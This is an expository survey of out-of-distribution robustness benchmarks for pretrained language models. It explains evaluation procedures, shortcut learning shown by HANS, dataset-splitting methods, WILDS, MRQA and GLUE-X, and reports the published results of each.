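# Out-of-distribution robustness benchmarks for pretrained language models

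## Fine-tuning on one dataset and testing on others

An out-of-distribution robustness benchmark is a set of labelled datasets for measuring how well a language model does a task on text from one source after learning the task on text from another. The models are pretrained, which means that researchers first train a neural network on large amounts of unlabelled text and then adapt it to a task. BERT, which Google released in 2018, and RoBERTa, a model of the same design that Facebook trained on more text, appear often in this literature.

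Researchers built most of these benchmarks between 2019 and 2023 because they worried that a high score on the usual test might be a poor guide to how well a model performs in use. The usual test uses held-out examples from the same dataset as the training examples, but a model in use has to process text on other topics, by other writers and from later years.

### The procedure

The benchmarks differ in their datasets and their scoring, but nearly all of them follow the same five steps.

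1. Choose a labelled dataset for one task, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, and hold part of it back. This is the in-distribution (ID) dataset.
2. Fine-tune a pretrained model on the rest, which means training its weights further on the labelled examples.
3. Score the fine-tuned model on the ID examples held back in step 1.
4. Score the same model, with its weights unchanged, on other datasets for the same task with the same labels. These are the out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets.
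5. Compare the scores.

In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned models on one collection of film reviews and tested them on another. They used two collections: SST-2, which holds short sentences from professional critics, and IMDb, which holds full-length reviews by ordinary viewers. After fine-tuning on SST-2, BERT Base, the smaller version of BERT, scored 91.9% on held-out SST-2 sentences and 87.5% on IMDb. RoBERTa scored 95.6% and 92.8%.

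The opposite direction, training on IMDb and testing on SST-2, shows more clearly why steps 4 and 5 are needed. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word, on IMDb. On held-out IMDb reviews it scored 89.9% and BERT Base scored 91.8%, so the two models would look nearly equal to anyone who stopped at step 3. On SST-2, where guessing gives roughly 50%, the LSTM fell to 63.7%, while BERT Base scored 87.6%.

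The word "distribution" has an exact meaning here. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, define a domain as a joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$, that is, an assignment of a probability to every pairing of a text with a label. A domain shift occurs when the source domain $S$, which supplies the training data, and the target domain $T$, which supplies the test data, have different joint distributions. For a model $f$ fine-tuned on examples from $S$:

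$$\text{ID accuracy} = P_{(x,y)\sim S}\,[f(x)=y]$$

$$\text{OOD accuracy} = P_{(x,y)\sim T}\,[f(x)=y]$$

$$\text{absolute drop} = \text{ID accuracy} - \text{OOD accuracy}$$

In practice a finite test set gives an estimate of each accuracy. BERT Base's absolute drop from SST-2 to IMDb is 4.4 percentage points. (Calderon and colleagues call this the source drop, to set it apart from a target drop, which takes a model trained on the target domain as its reference point.)

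This definition is hard to apply in practice. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that "domain" has no clear and consistent meaning in the field, and benchmark builders never have access to $P(X,Y)$, only to datasets. Two datasets can differ in their texts, in how common each label is, and in the rule annotators used to assign the labels. Most benchmark builders intend to vary only the texts, which statisticians call covariate shift. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) warn in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* that constructing test data often changes the other two as well.

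If a model fine-tuned on MRPC does worse on QQP, the absolute drop combines the effects of several differences between these two paraphrase datasets. MRPC consists of sentence pairs from online news, 68% of which are labeled equivalent in meaning, while QQP consists of question pairs from the website Quora, only 37% of which are. The standard for "equivalent" may differ too. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) found it difficult to write short instructions that would reproduce QQP's labels.

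Step 4 also excludes methods from the large neighbouring literature on domain adaptation, which use target data during training. Some of these methods need labelled target examples. Others need only unlabelled target text, for instance to train the model until a second classifier can no longer tell from its internal representations which domain a text came from. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded adaptation because they wanted to measure robustness to unforeseen shifts, and *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) likewise allows no target data, labelled or unlabelled. The same reasoning applies to picking the best of several training runs by its OOD score, which is, in a weak sense, training on the target.

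This method assumes that researchers know which labelled data the model learned the task from. They do for BERT, but not for most instruction-tuned models, which are large language models that developers train further on many tasks phrased as instructions.

### The recurring tasks

Five tasks come up throughout. The examples below are simplified.

| Task | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | "I like this movie." | Positive |
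| Natural language inference (NLI) | Premise: "Two dogs are running through a field." Hypothesis: "There are some animals outdoors." | Entailment |
| Paraphrase identification | "How can I learn to swim?" and "What is the best way to learn swimming?" | Equivalent |
| Extractive question answering | A passage on the history of a soft drink, with the question "Who created it?" | The words in the passage that name the creator |
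| Named entity recognition | "Marie Curie worked in Paris." | "Marie Curie": person; "Paris": place |

In NLI, the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (labeled "neutral"). For the premise about the dogs, "Pets are sitting" is a contradiction. Most studies train on MNLI, which has 393,000 training pairs with premises from sources as different as fiction, government reports and transcribed speech.

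Accuracy works for the first three tasks. In question answering and entity recognition, the model marks stretches of text, so researchers usually report an F1 score, which combines the share of marked words or names that are correct with the share of correct ones that the model marked. The drop is then the difference between F1 scores.

Matching labels across datasets is often not trivial. Some NLI datasets have two labels while MNLI has three, so researchers usually merge "neutral" and "contradiction" into "not entailment".

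### Why researchers stopped trusting held-out accuracy

Much of this work starts from GLUE, a benchmark that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from nine existing English datasets, including SST-2, MNLI, MRPC and QQP. Developers fine-tuned a model on the training data, uploaded its answers to the test questions, and received a single average score on a public leaderboard. The test examples came from the same sources as the training examples, apart from a few deliberate exceptions, such as a section of MNLI's test set with genres absent from training.

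The best score rose quickly, from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 by late May 2019, when Nangia and Bowman published an estimate of 87.1 for human performance. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) report in *SuperGLUE* that the best model had reached 88.4 by early July.

That comparison favoured the models. Nangia and Bowman hired crowdworkers without special expertise, trained them on 20 examples per task, and took the majority vote of five workers on each test item. They called the resulting human score conservative. On the items where all five workers agreed, people averaged 93.7 and BERT 83.5. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) devotes a section to the unreliability of such human baselines. On QQP, BERT beat the crowdworkers by more than 12 F1 points, after fine-tuning on 364,000 examples whose labelling rule Nangia and Bowman had struggled to put into words.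 BERT had most likely learned patterns in that dataset's labels rather than how to understand questions better than people do.

GLUE included a small diagnostic set of NLI pairs that experts wrote to cover particular phenomena, such as double negation. On a correlation scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the 2019 models scored 0.42 on this set, while people scored 0.80. On some phenomena, the models did no better than chance.

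The explanation that became widely accepted is that models learn shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in the training set but are not what the task is about. For example, crowdworkers asked to write a contradiction of a sentence often just negate it, so words like "no" and "never" come to predict the label "contradiction". Yang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing*, describe other shortcuts, such as the length of the hypothesis in NLI. Another occurs when a passage contains only one date, so a model can answer any "when" question without reading the rest. Shortcuts work as well on the ID test set as in training because the same people wrote both sets of examples in the same way, so a high ID score can reflect shortcuts rather than skill at the task.

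The best-known demonstration is HANS, a test set for NLI by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They suspected that models label a pair "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Consider this pair:

> Premise: The doctor was paid by the actor.
> Hypothesis: The doctor paid the actor.

A premise can contain every word of a hypothesis without entailing it, but few training examples in MNLI would teach a model this. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis and entails it, and only 261 in which it contains every word but does not entail it. In about half of those 261, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, which a model can use as a cue instead.

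HANS contains 30,000 premise-hypothesis pairs generated from templates. They cover general word overlap and two narrower types, in which the hypothesis repeats either an unbroken run of words from the premise or a complete grammatical unit. The overlap suggests "entailment", which is the correct answer for half of the pairs. BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, it scored at least 95% on the pairs where "entailment" was correct. On the pairs where "entailment" was wrong, it scored 16%, 4% and 16% on the three types of overlap, with chance at 50%.

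Difficulty alone does not seem to explain BERT's errors, which fell nearly all on one label, as they would if BERT relied on word overlap. Crowdworkers found the sentences harder than MNLI, with 76% correct (linguists got 97%), but their errors were split almost equally between the two labels.

A follow-up experiment in the same paper is in some ways stronger evidence against relying on held-out accuracy than the headline result. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data and fine-tuned BERT again. All its HANS scores rose to about 100%, while its MNLI score moved only from 84.1% to 84.4%. ID accuracy was therefore nearly the same for a model that failed almost completely on these constructions and one that handled them. The improvement generalized only partly, though. When they left some templates out of the added data, BERT did well on several of the missing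 ones but got 0% on passive sentences whose correct label was "entailment", probably because the passives in the added data all had the opposite label.

### Three kinds of test under one name

HANS and the IMDb reviews are each out-of-distribution for some models but have little else in common. Li and colleagues sort out-of-distribution tests into three lines of research, which developed separately and differ in how they obtain test examples.

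*Natural domain shift* tests a model on unaltered text written by people that comes from a different source or covers a different subject than the fine-tuning data. For example, a model fine-tuned on SST-2 can be tested on IMDb, and a model trained on reviews of American restaurants can be tested on reviews of Chinese ones. Building such a test requires some knowledge of the domains but doesn't require knowledge of the model.

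*Challenge sets*, which Li and colleagues call debiased data, target shortcuts. Usually the builder knows of a shortcut and writes examples in which it gives the wrong answer. HANS does this for NLI. For paraphrase, PAWS scrambles the words of a sentence to make pairs that use the same words but differ in meaning. A builder without a particular shortcut in mind can instead filter out examples that a simple classifier can solve from superficial patterns. The metric is the same as on the ID data, so the absolute drop is still meaningful.

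*Adversarial edits* target one trained model. A program searches for small changes to test examples, such as "plcae" for "place" or a synonym for a key word, that change the model's answer but wouldn't change a human reader's. Accuracy on the resulting examples is uninformative because the program kept only those the model gets wrong, so researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of test examples for which the program found a working edit. If someone saves the edited examples and runs a second model on them, they become a fixed test set, and accuracy is a useful measure again.

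The same model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned BERT Base on the telephone conversations in MNLI and tested it on two other genres from the same collection. It scored 81.4% on telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations, so its score hardly dropped. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned the same size of BERT on all of MNLI and got the 4% and 16% on HANS reported above. BERT coped with a change of topic and style within one dataset but failed on a construction that MNLI rarely contains, so neither of these OOD results for NLI predicts the other.

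*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) distinguishes diversity shift, in which test inputs come from a region the training data didn't cover, from correlation shift, in which a misleading pattern in the training data weakens or reverses at test time. HANS is close to a pure case of correlation shift. A natural change of source can cause both, and the benchmark's builder usually doesn't know in what proportion.

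Researchers disagree about which tests deserve the most weight. Calderon and colleagues consider challenge sets useful for diagnosis but say they overstate how fragile models are on ordinary text. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude adversarial edits because they are often remote from real use. Li and colleagues, however, point out that rare and unnatural text matters a great deal when someone has a motive to produce it, for example to slip abusive posts past a filter. *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that the shifts in earlier studies were mostly too easy to reveal much.

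Benchmarks have not always separated different kinds of distribution shift. For textual entailment, GLUE-X lists both HANS and SciTail, a set of science questions recast as NLI, under the heading "OOD". Averaging the two scores combines a test of one known shortcut with a test of a new subject, so a reader who sees only the average cannot tell which dataset lowered it.

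## Making a distribution shift by splitting or pairing datasets

Labelling text is expensive, so most benchmark builders make a distribution shift out of datasets that already exist. They split one dataset into parts that differ in a known way, pair two datasets built for the same task, or keep some datasets or authors out of training. A few have paid for new test sets. The choice of method determines what changes besides the text, and therefore what a drop in the score can mean.

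### Splitting one dataset or pairing two

Hendrycks and colleagues used the two easiest methods in one benchmark of seven datasets. They paired SST-2 and IMDb, two collections of film reviews that were later criticized as too alike to test much. They split the other five datasets by metadata, the information stored with each text about where it came from.

| Dataset | Task and metric | Parts |
|---|---|---|
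| Yelp | Positive or negative restaurant review; accuracy | American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese food |
| Amazon | Star rating of a product review, 1 to 5; accuracy | Five kinds of clothing, music, films |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are in meaning; correlation with human ratings | Two sources of news sentences, two of captions |
| ReCoRD | Questions on news articles; share of answers that match exactly | CNN, Daily Mail |
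| MNLI | NLI; accuracy | Telephone conversations, letters, face-to-face conversations |

They compared thirteen models. The simplest was a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. Several LSTMs and other older networks used word2vec or GloVe, which are ready-made lists of vectors for individual words. The rest were mostly pretrained transformers, the family that includes BERT and RoBERTa.

The contrast between old and new models was sharpest on STS-B. An LSTM trained on image captions scored 75.7 on other image captions and 38.3 on video captions, where 100 would be a perfect correlation. RoBERTa scored 94.2 and 94.3. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the LSTM's decline as "over 35%", but that is the difference in points, and the LSTM lost about half of its image-caption score.

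RoBERTa was not robust to every shift, though. When it was trained on news headlines and tested on MSRpar, another set of news sentences, its score fell from 91.3 to 75.5, and BERT Large's fell from 88.3 to 63.6. Both sources are classed as news, so the genre label was a poor predictor of how hard the shift would be.

On most of the other splits, pretrained models lost little or no accuracy. BERT Base, for example, scored nearly the same across the MNLI genres, and RoBERTa's scores were even closer together (89.6% on telephone conversations, 90.0% on letters and 89.4% on face-to-face conversations). No pretrained model lost more than 2.8 points between any two cuisines on Yelp, and several gained. On Amazon, BERT Base performed well when moved from men's to women's clothing but badly when moved from baby clothing to music.

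When a dataset is split by source, a drop in accuracy from one source to the other can come from harder questions rather than from the distribution shift. On ReCoRD, BERT Base trained on CNN articles answered 53.2% of CNN questions and 46.7% of Daily Mail questions correctly. After training on the Daily Mail, it still did better on CNN (51.8%) than on the Daily Mail (48.2%), so the CNN questions seem to be easier for this model whichever source it trains on. On the same test set, training on the other newspaper lowered accuracy by only about 1.5 points, so most of the 6.5-point drop from CNN to the Daily Mail comes from the difficulty of the questions.

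The benchmark also allowed some comparisons between pretrained models.

- **Size.** BERT Large lost 5.3 points from SST-2 to IMDb, and BERT Base lost 4.4. Larger versions of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, did not narrow the gap either. In image classification, larger models had narrowed it. BERT Large still had the higher accuracy on IMDb (88.3% against 87.5%), so the finding concerns the gap and doesn't mean that the smaller model is the better choice.
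- **Distillation.** DistilBERT is a small model that its developers trained to imitate BERT. It lost 10.2 points from CNN to the Daily Mail, against 6.6 for BERT Base. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that distillation can reduce robustness. The harm is not universal: on Yelp, DistilBERT trained on American restaurants gained about two points on each of the other cuisines.
- **Pretraining data.** RoBERTa lost only 2.8 points from SST-2 to IMDb, roughly half as much as BERT Large. Hendrycks and colleagues point to its larger and more varied pretraining text. Quantity alone can't be the explanation, because the GloVe vectors come from roughly 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and BERT from about 3 billion, yet the GloVe models were much less robust.

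These results are for models from 2018 and 2019, and each comparison includes only a few models. RoBERTa's training also differs from BERT's in more than its data, so the third finding is best read as a plausible guess.

### Detecting inputs from outside the distribution

In the second half of their study, Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether models can detect inputs they can't handle, so that they could decline to answer. Researchers call this OOD detection, and "out-of-distribution" has a looser meaning here than elsewhere in this literature. The team fine-tuned models on SST-2 and then gave them text mostly unrelated to film reviews, such as newsgroup posts about motorcycles and sentences from translation datasets. Most of these texts have no correct sentiment label, so the test doesn't measure accuracy.

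Their detector uses only the model's confidence, meaning the probability $\max_y p(y \mid x)$ that the model assigns to its preferred label. It flags an input as foreign when the confidence is below some threshold $t$. A high threshold catches more foreign text but also raises more false alarms on ordinary film reviews. To compare models fairly, Hendrycks and colleagues set $t$ separately for each model so that it catches 95% of the foreign inputs, and then count the false alarms:

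$$\text{FAR95} = P_{x \sim S}\,[\max_y p(y \mid x) < t], \quad \text{with } t \text{ such that } P_{x \sim O}\,[\max_y p(y \mid x) < t] = 0.95$$

Here $S$ is the SST-2 test data and $O$ is the foreign text. Lower scores are better. A detector that flags inputs at random has to flag 95% of all inputs to catch 95% of the foreign text, so the chance score is 95%.

The older models were close to chance, with false alarm rates averaging 88% for the bag-of-words model and 92% for an LSTM across five out-of-distribution datasets. On newsgroup posts, the bag-of-words model's rate was 100%, which is worse than chance, because it was generally more confident on posts about motorcycles and computer hardware than on the film reviews it was trained for. BERT Large averaged 30.5% and BERT Base 33.0%. RoBERTa, the most robust model in the first half of the study, averaged 43.0%, so staying accurate under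 a shift and detecting one seem to be partly separate abilities. Even at 30.5%, a model in practical use would reject nearly a third of the reviews it was built to classify.

Later work found a much better detector for some shifts. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) used RoBERTa without fine-tuning to turn each text into a vector, and flagged texts whose vectors lay far from those of the ID data. They report FPR95, the share of foreign texts the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of the ID texts. This is not comparable to the earlier error rate, despite the similar name. With newsgroup posts as the ID data and sentence pairs from RTE, an entailment dataset, as the foreign text, FPR95 was 0%, compared with 24.8% for the best fine-tuned version.

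The method failed when the foreign texts came from the same source and differed only in topic. When they were news items on unfamiliar topics, at least 84.5% went undetected, compared with 46.5% after ordinary fine-tuning.

One of their results shows why detection can't replace a test of accuracy. With IMDb as the ID data, their detector flagged all but 0.4% of SST-2 sentences as out-of-distribution. But a RoBERTa model that Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned on IMDb labelled 91.0% of SST-2 sentences correctly. A system that rejected every input the detector flagged would therefore lose many correct answers.

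### Holding out whole datasets

A single pair of datasets gives a single drop, which might be peculiar to that pair. Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019), in *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, describe a competition that used 18 question-answering datasets instead. The organisers converted all of them to one format, in which the answer is a stretch of words in the passage, and divided them into three groups of six:

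- six for training, including SQuAD, whose questions crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs
- six that teams could use to check their systems during development but not to train them
- six whose identity the organisers kept secret until the end.

The final score was the average F1 score across the twelve datasets outside the training group, weighted equally. The secret group reduces the benefit of picking whichever system happens to score best on the visible datasets.

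Ten teams took part. The organisers' BERT-Large system scored 61.8 on the twelve test datasets. The winner, Baidu's D-Net, scored 72.5 by combining two newer pretrained models, XLNet and ERNIE 2.0. On held-out examples from the six training datasets, BERT-Large scored 76.3 and D-Net scored 84.1.

D-Net beat the BERT-Large system by 11.5 points on the six datasets that teams could see and by 10.0 on the six they couldn't, so there is little sign that its advantage came from tuning to the visible ones. Much of the progress probably came from better pretrained models, since the top three teams all used XLNet. One team trained its system to make it hard for a second classifier to tell which dataset a question came from, hoping the system would learn features that work across datasets. This added 1.9 points to BERT-Base but only 0.4 to BERT-Large.

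The benchmark doesn't really show how much of the gap between 76.3 and 61.8 is due to the shift, because the datasets also differ in difficulty. BERT-Large's scores on the twelve datasets ranged from 41.4 to 84.7, so some were far easier than the training datasets and others far harder. As a partial check, Fisch and colleagues took the six datasets with development data and fine-tuned BERT-Large on a small sample of each, between about 700 and 3,000 questions. This raised its score by 4.6 points on average, but it caught up with D-Net on only one of the six, even though D-Net had trained on no examples from these datasets. Unfamiliarity with the target data therefore explains some of BERT-Large's low scores, but probably not most of them.

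The datasets differ widely. Their passages come from encyclopedia articles, film plots, school exams and transcribed lectures, and their questions come from crowdworkers, biologists and search engine users, among others. Some of these people wrote their questions while looking at the passage, which encouraged them to reuse its words, while others never saw it. Because of this variety, a high average score is impressive, but the cause of a low score on any one dataset is hard to identify.

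### Holding out users and groups

To limit the differences between training and test data, a benchmark builder can split a single dataset by who wrote the text or whom it mentions. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) includes ten datasets with shifts of this kind. Most contain images, but two contain ordinary text: Amazon reviews and CivilComments, a collection of comments on online articles.

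They treat a dataset as a mixture of domains. Each domain $d$, such as one reviewer, has its own distribution $P_d$, and the shift is a change in the weights:

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

Koh and colleagues call it domain generalization when none of the test domains appear in training. When all of them appear but some are rare, they call it subpopulation shift, and they usually score the model on the domain where it does worst. Rare domains hardly affect an average score, so it would hide failures on them.

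The Amazon task is to predict a review's star rating. Koh and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT on 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people and tested it on 75 reviews from each of a different set of people. They computed the model's accuracy for each reviewer and reported the 10th percentile, which was 53.8%. Accuracy averaged 71.9% and ranged from 12% to 100% across individual reviewers.

The gap of 18.1 points overstates the effect of the shift. With only 75 reviews each, some reviewers would get a low accuracy by chance even if the model were equally good for everyone. Koh and colleagues calculate that chance alone would put the 10th percentile at 65.4%, which accounts for 6.5 of the 18.1 points. Most of the remainder isn't due to unfamiliar reviewers either. On new reviews by people who were in the training set, the model scored 74.7% on average and 57.3% at the 10th percentile, so holding out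 the reviewers lowered each measure by only about three points. The model does badly for some people whether or not it has seen their writing before, possibly because their text contains little information about the rating they gave.

In CivilComments, the task is to decide whether a comment is toxic. Earlier classifiers had learned to associate toxicity with the mere mention of some demographic groups. Koh and colleagues therefore sorted comments by which of eight identities they mention (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White) and by whether they are toxic. This gives 16 groups, which overlap because a comment can mention several identities. DistilBERT's accuracy was 92.2% on average and 56.0% on the worst group.

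Toxic comments are a minority of the data, so a model can reach high average accuracy while missing many of them. When Koh and colleagues trained on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, accuracy on the worst group rose to 69.2% and average accuracy fell to 89.8%. Label imbalance therefore accounted for more than a third of the original gap. The shortcut is clearer in a model trained to balance its errors on the two labels, which correctly classified 92.6% of the non-toxic comments that mention Christians but only 72.2% of those that mention Black people.

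Worst-group scores are noisier than average scores because some groups are small. Across repeated training runs, the standard deviation was 3.6 points for the worst group and 0.1 for the average. Annotators may also disagree more about comments on some groups, which would lower accuracy there for any model. Koh and colleagues had too few examples to check this by training a separate model for each group. The CivilComments test data also come from the same website as the training data, though from different articles. The test data are therefore in-distribution by the definition most common in this literature, and the shift lies entirely in how the scores are weighted.

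It is also worth knowing how these datasets got into the benchmark. Koh and colleagues included a dataset only if the shift caused a large drop, and they report several that failed this test:

- **Time, Amazon.** A BERT model trained on reviews up to 2013 was at most 1.1 points worse on later reviews than a model trained on those later years.
- **Time, Yelp.** The largest difference in the same comparison was 3.1 points.
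- **Product category, Amazon.** After training on four categories, a model scored 75.2% on clothing, where one trained on clothing scored 83.0%. For most other categories the difference was modest or absent.

The drops in WILDS are real, but they say little about how large a drop to expect from a shift picked at random.

### Collecting fresh test sets

None of these methods can change the source of the text while keeping the annotation process fixed. That requires labeling new text by the original process. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) did this for SQuAD in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. They obtained much of the original code and used the same interface, instructions, worker qualifications and pay (adjusted for inflation) to collect four new test sets of roughly 8,000 to 10,000 questions each. The passages came from Wikipedia, as in SQuAD,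 and from New York Times articles, Reddit posts, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products.

The new Wikipedia set is a control. If scores had fallen sharply on it, the cause could have been some accident of the new data collection, or years of developers tuning their models to the original test. In fact the more than 100 models scored only 1.5 F1 points lower on average, which leaves little room for either explanation. Compared with the original test, the average drop was:

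| New passages | Average drop of the models (F1) | Drop of the human readers (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 |

The human readers were the researchers, who practised on 500 training questions and then answered about 1,000 from each set. They are a stronger comparison than untrained crowdworkers, and their scores show that the Reddit and Amazon questions still have clear answers. The humans scored 95.1 on SQuAD and 92.1 on Amazon, while BERT-Large scored 92.7 and 80.8. The humans also lost 2.7 points on the new Wikipedia set, so the change of source itself had almost no effect on them. Models that scored higher on SQuAD generally scored higher on the new sets too, and the relationship was nearly linear.

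Miller and colleagues then looked for what makes Reddit and Amazon difficult. They sorted the questions by answer type, by how far the question's grammar differs from the passage's, and by the reasoning required. The new sets contain somewhat different mixtures of questions, but adjusting for the mixture on any of these measures explained only a small part of the drop.

The researchers attribute the drop purely to the source text, which is nearly right. The experiment holds the annotation process fixed, but workers write the questions after reading the passage, so different passages also lead to different questions. In samples the researchers labelled by hand, about 8% of the original SQuAD questions required outside knowledge to match their wording to the passage, compared with 19% for Amazon and 20% for Reddit.

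### What changes along with the text

| Construction | What the builder wants to vary | What else can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting by metadata (Yelp, MNLI, ReCoRD) | Topic, source or style | Difficulty of the parts |
| Pairing datasets (SST-2 and IMDb) | Style, length and author | Labelling rules, balance of labels, difficulty |
| Holding out datasets (MRQA) | Passages and kinds of question | Labelling rules, conversion to a common format, difficulty |
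| Holding out users (Amazon in WILDS) | Author | How much each author's text reveals about the label |
| Scoring by group (CivilComments) | Weight given to each group | Balance of labels and annotator disagreement in each group |
| Collecting fresh test sets (SQuAD) | Source of the passages | The questions that workers think of |

Some of these side effects can be measured. Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2023), in *How to Handle Different Types of Out-of-Distribution Scenarios in Computational Argumentation?*, compared training and test data for eleven tasks, most of them about arguments and opinions. They measured the difference in meaning by grouping all the texts into two clusters and scoring how well these matched the training and test sets, with 100 for a perfect match. Four tasks that each split a single English dataset by topic scored between 29 and 79. In these tasks, the average length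 of the texts differed by at most 2.2 words, and three of the four had similar proportions of labels in training and test data. A task that combined three stance-detection datasets (deciding whether a text is for or against something) scored 87 for meaning, but its texts also differed in average length by 61 words, and its labels were far more unbalanced than in any topic split.

Splitting a single dataset doesn't remove every unintended difference, however. Product reviews split by category had identical label proportions but differed in length by about 60 words.

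Labelling rules are harder to check, because the same label can mean different things in two datasets. Hired annotators judged the sentences in SST-2, whereas an IMDb label comes from the reviewer's star rating. If a reviewer complains at length but gives eight stars, the review is labelled positive, and a model trained on SST-2 may be marked wrong for reasonably predicting negative.

Converting a dataset can also change the task. RACE, a set of English exams for Chinese high schools, was multiple-choice before the MRQA organisers removed the options to fit their format. Fisch and colleagues warn that without the options, the passage may contain several correct answers to a question, but the scoring accepts only one. BERT-Large got its lowest score, 41.4, on RACE, and we can't tell from the score alone how much of that is due to the difficulty of the exams and how much to the conversion.

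## GLUE-X: new test sets for models trained on GLUE

*GLUE-X* covers eight tasks instead of one, so it required several conversions like the one for RACE. Yang and colleagues kept GLUE's training data but took their test data from elsewhere, so a model learns each task exactly as it would for the GLUE leaderboard. *GLUE-X* leaves out GLUE's ninth task, WNLI, because that task has too little data.

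| Training data | What the model decides | OOD test sets (number of examples) |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Whether a review is positive or negative | IMDb (50,000), Yelp (598,000), Amazon (4,000,000), Flipkart (205,041) |
| MNLI | Entailment, contradiction or neutral | MNLI mismatched (9,832), SNLI (570,152), SICK (9,840) |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | NewsQA, rewritten (119,525) |
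| RTE | Whether a premise entails a hypothesis | SciTail (26,527), HANS (60,000) |
| MRPC | Whether two news sentences mean the same | QQP (404,276), Twitter (16,777) |
| QQP | Whether two questions mean the same | MRPC (4,076), Twitter (16,777) |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are in meaning | SICK (9,840) |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable | Grammar Test (304,277) |

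Yang and colleagues count 15 test sets, which is correct if SICK is counted twice, but they give the number as 14 in the project's code repository. One of the sets, "MNLI mismatched", was already part of GLUE. It is the section of the MNLI test with genres that don't appear in the training data, and BERT Large scored 85.9% on it in 2019, compared with 86.7% on the matched section.

### Making the labels match

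A test set qualified only if it had the same kind of labels as the training set. Most did already, but three needed work.

Each sentence pair in SICK has two labels. The entailment label can be used for MNLI unchanged. The other label is an average human rating of how close the two sentences are in meaning, which Yang and colleagues rounded to a whole number from 0 to 4 to make five classes. Rounding discards some information, since two pairs whose ratings differ by almost a full point can end up in the same class.

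NewsQA consists of questions about news articles. Yang and colleagues converted it to the format of QNLI, which pairs questions from the question-answering dataset SQuAD with single sentences.

For CoLA, GLUE-X introduces a new dataset, Grammar Test, built from high school English exams. In the exam questions, students fill a gap by choosing one of several options. The right option gives an acceptable example, and a wrong one gives an unacceptable example, such as "Is there a post office near here? Yes, there isn't". Grammar Test examples can run to several sentences, while CoLA's are single sentences. An exam option can also be wrong because of its meaning, so some examples labelled unacceptable may contain no grammatical error.

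### Relative drop and Friedman rank

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned 19 models on each task. (They also tested GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but by prompting, so those scores aren't comparable.) Each model's overall score is the average of its eight task scores, and the drop is a share of the ID score:

$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{\text{ID score} - \text{OOD score}}{\text{ID score}}$$

The best model was ELECTRA-large, a BERT-like model pretrained to spot words that another network has replaced. It averaged 89.18 on GLUE and 74.62 on GLUE-X, a drop of 14.56 points, or 16.33% of its GLUE score. The relative drop averaged 20.05% across the 19 models, and the smallest GPT-2 did worst at 22.88%.

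The true drops are probably a little smaller than these. GLUE's test labels are private, so the ID scores come from its validation sets. Yang and colleagues also used those sets to choose each model's settings and best checkpoint, which tends to inflate the ID score, especially on small datasets like RTE.

A model with a smaller relative drop can still be the worse choice. T5-small had the fifth smallest relative drop (18.57%) and ELECTRA-base the fifteenth (21.11%), but ELECTRA-base scored higher on both GLUE (85.92 against 80.35) and GLUE-X (67.78 against 65.43).

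The second summary, the Friedman rank, is the average of a model's positions on the $n$ tasks:

$$\text{rank}_F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{rank}_i$$

ELECTRA-large came first on four tasks (SST-2, QQP, STS-B and CoLA), second on RTE, third on MNLI and QNLI, and fifth on MRPC, for an average rank of 2.13 (17 / 8). Average rank is unaffected by the tasks' different scales, but it ignores how far apart the models' scores are. T5-large is close behind at 2.38. The gap in average score looks bigger, at 1.81 points, but CoLA accounts for 1.44 of them. On the other seven tasks, ELECTRA-large averages 79.9 and T5-large 79.5.

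### Architecture and size

Yang and colleagues conclude that a model's architecture affects its OOD robustness more than its size does. They point to T5, whose three versions have similar relative drops in performance even though the largest has twelve times as many parameters as the smallest. The full set of results supports this conclusion less well than the T5 results do.

| Family | Smallest version | Middle version | Largest version |
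|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA | 20.17% (13M) | 21.11% (109M) | 16.33% (334M) |
| T5 | 18.57% (61M) | 18.47% (223M) | 16.98% (738M) |
| RoBERTa | 19.40% (125M) | – | 18.46% (355M) |
| BART | 20.65% (139M) | – | 19.15% (406M) |
| XLNet | 21.50% (117M) | – | 19.67% (360M) |
| GPT-2 | 22.88% (124M) | 20.54% (355M) | 20.47% (774M) |
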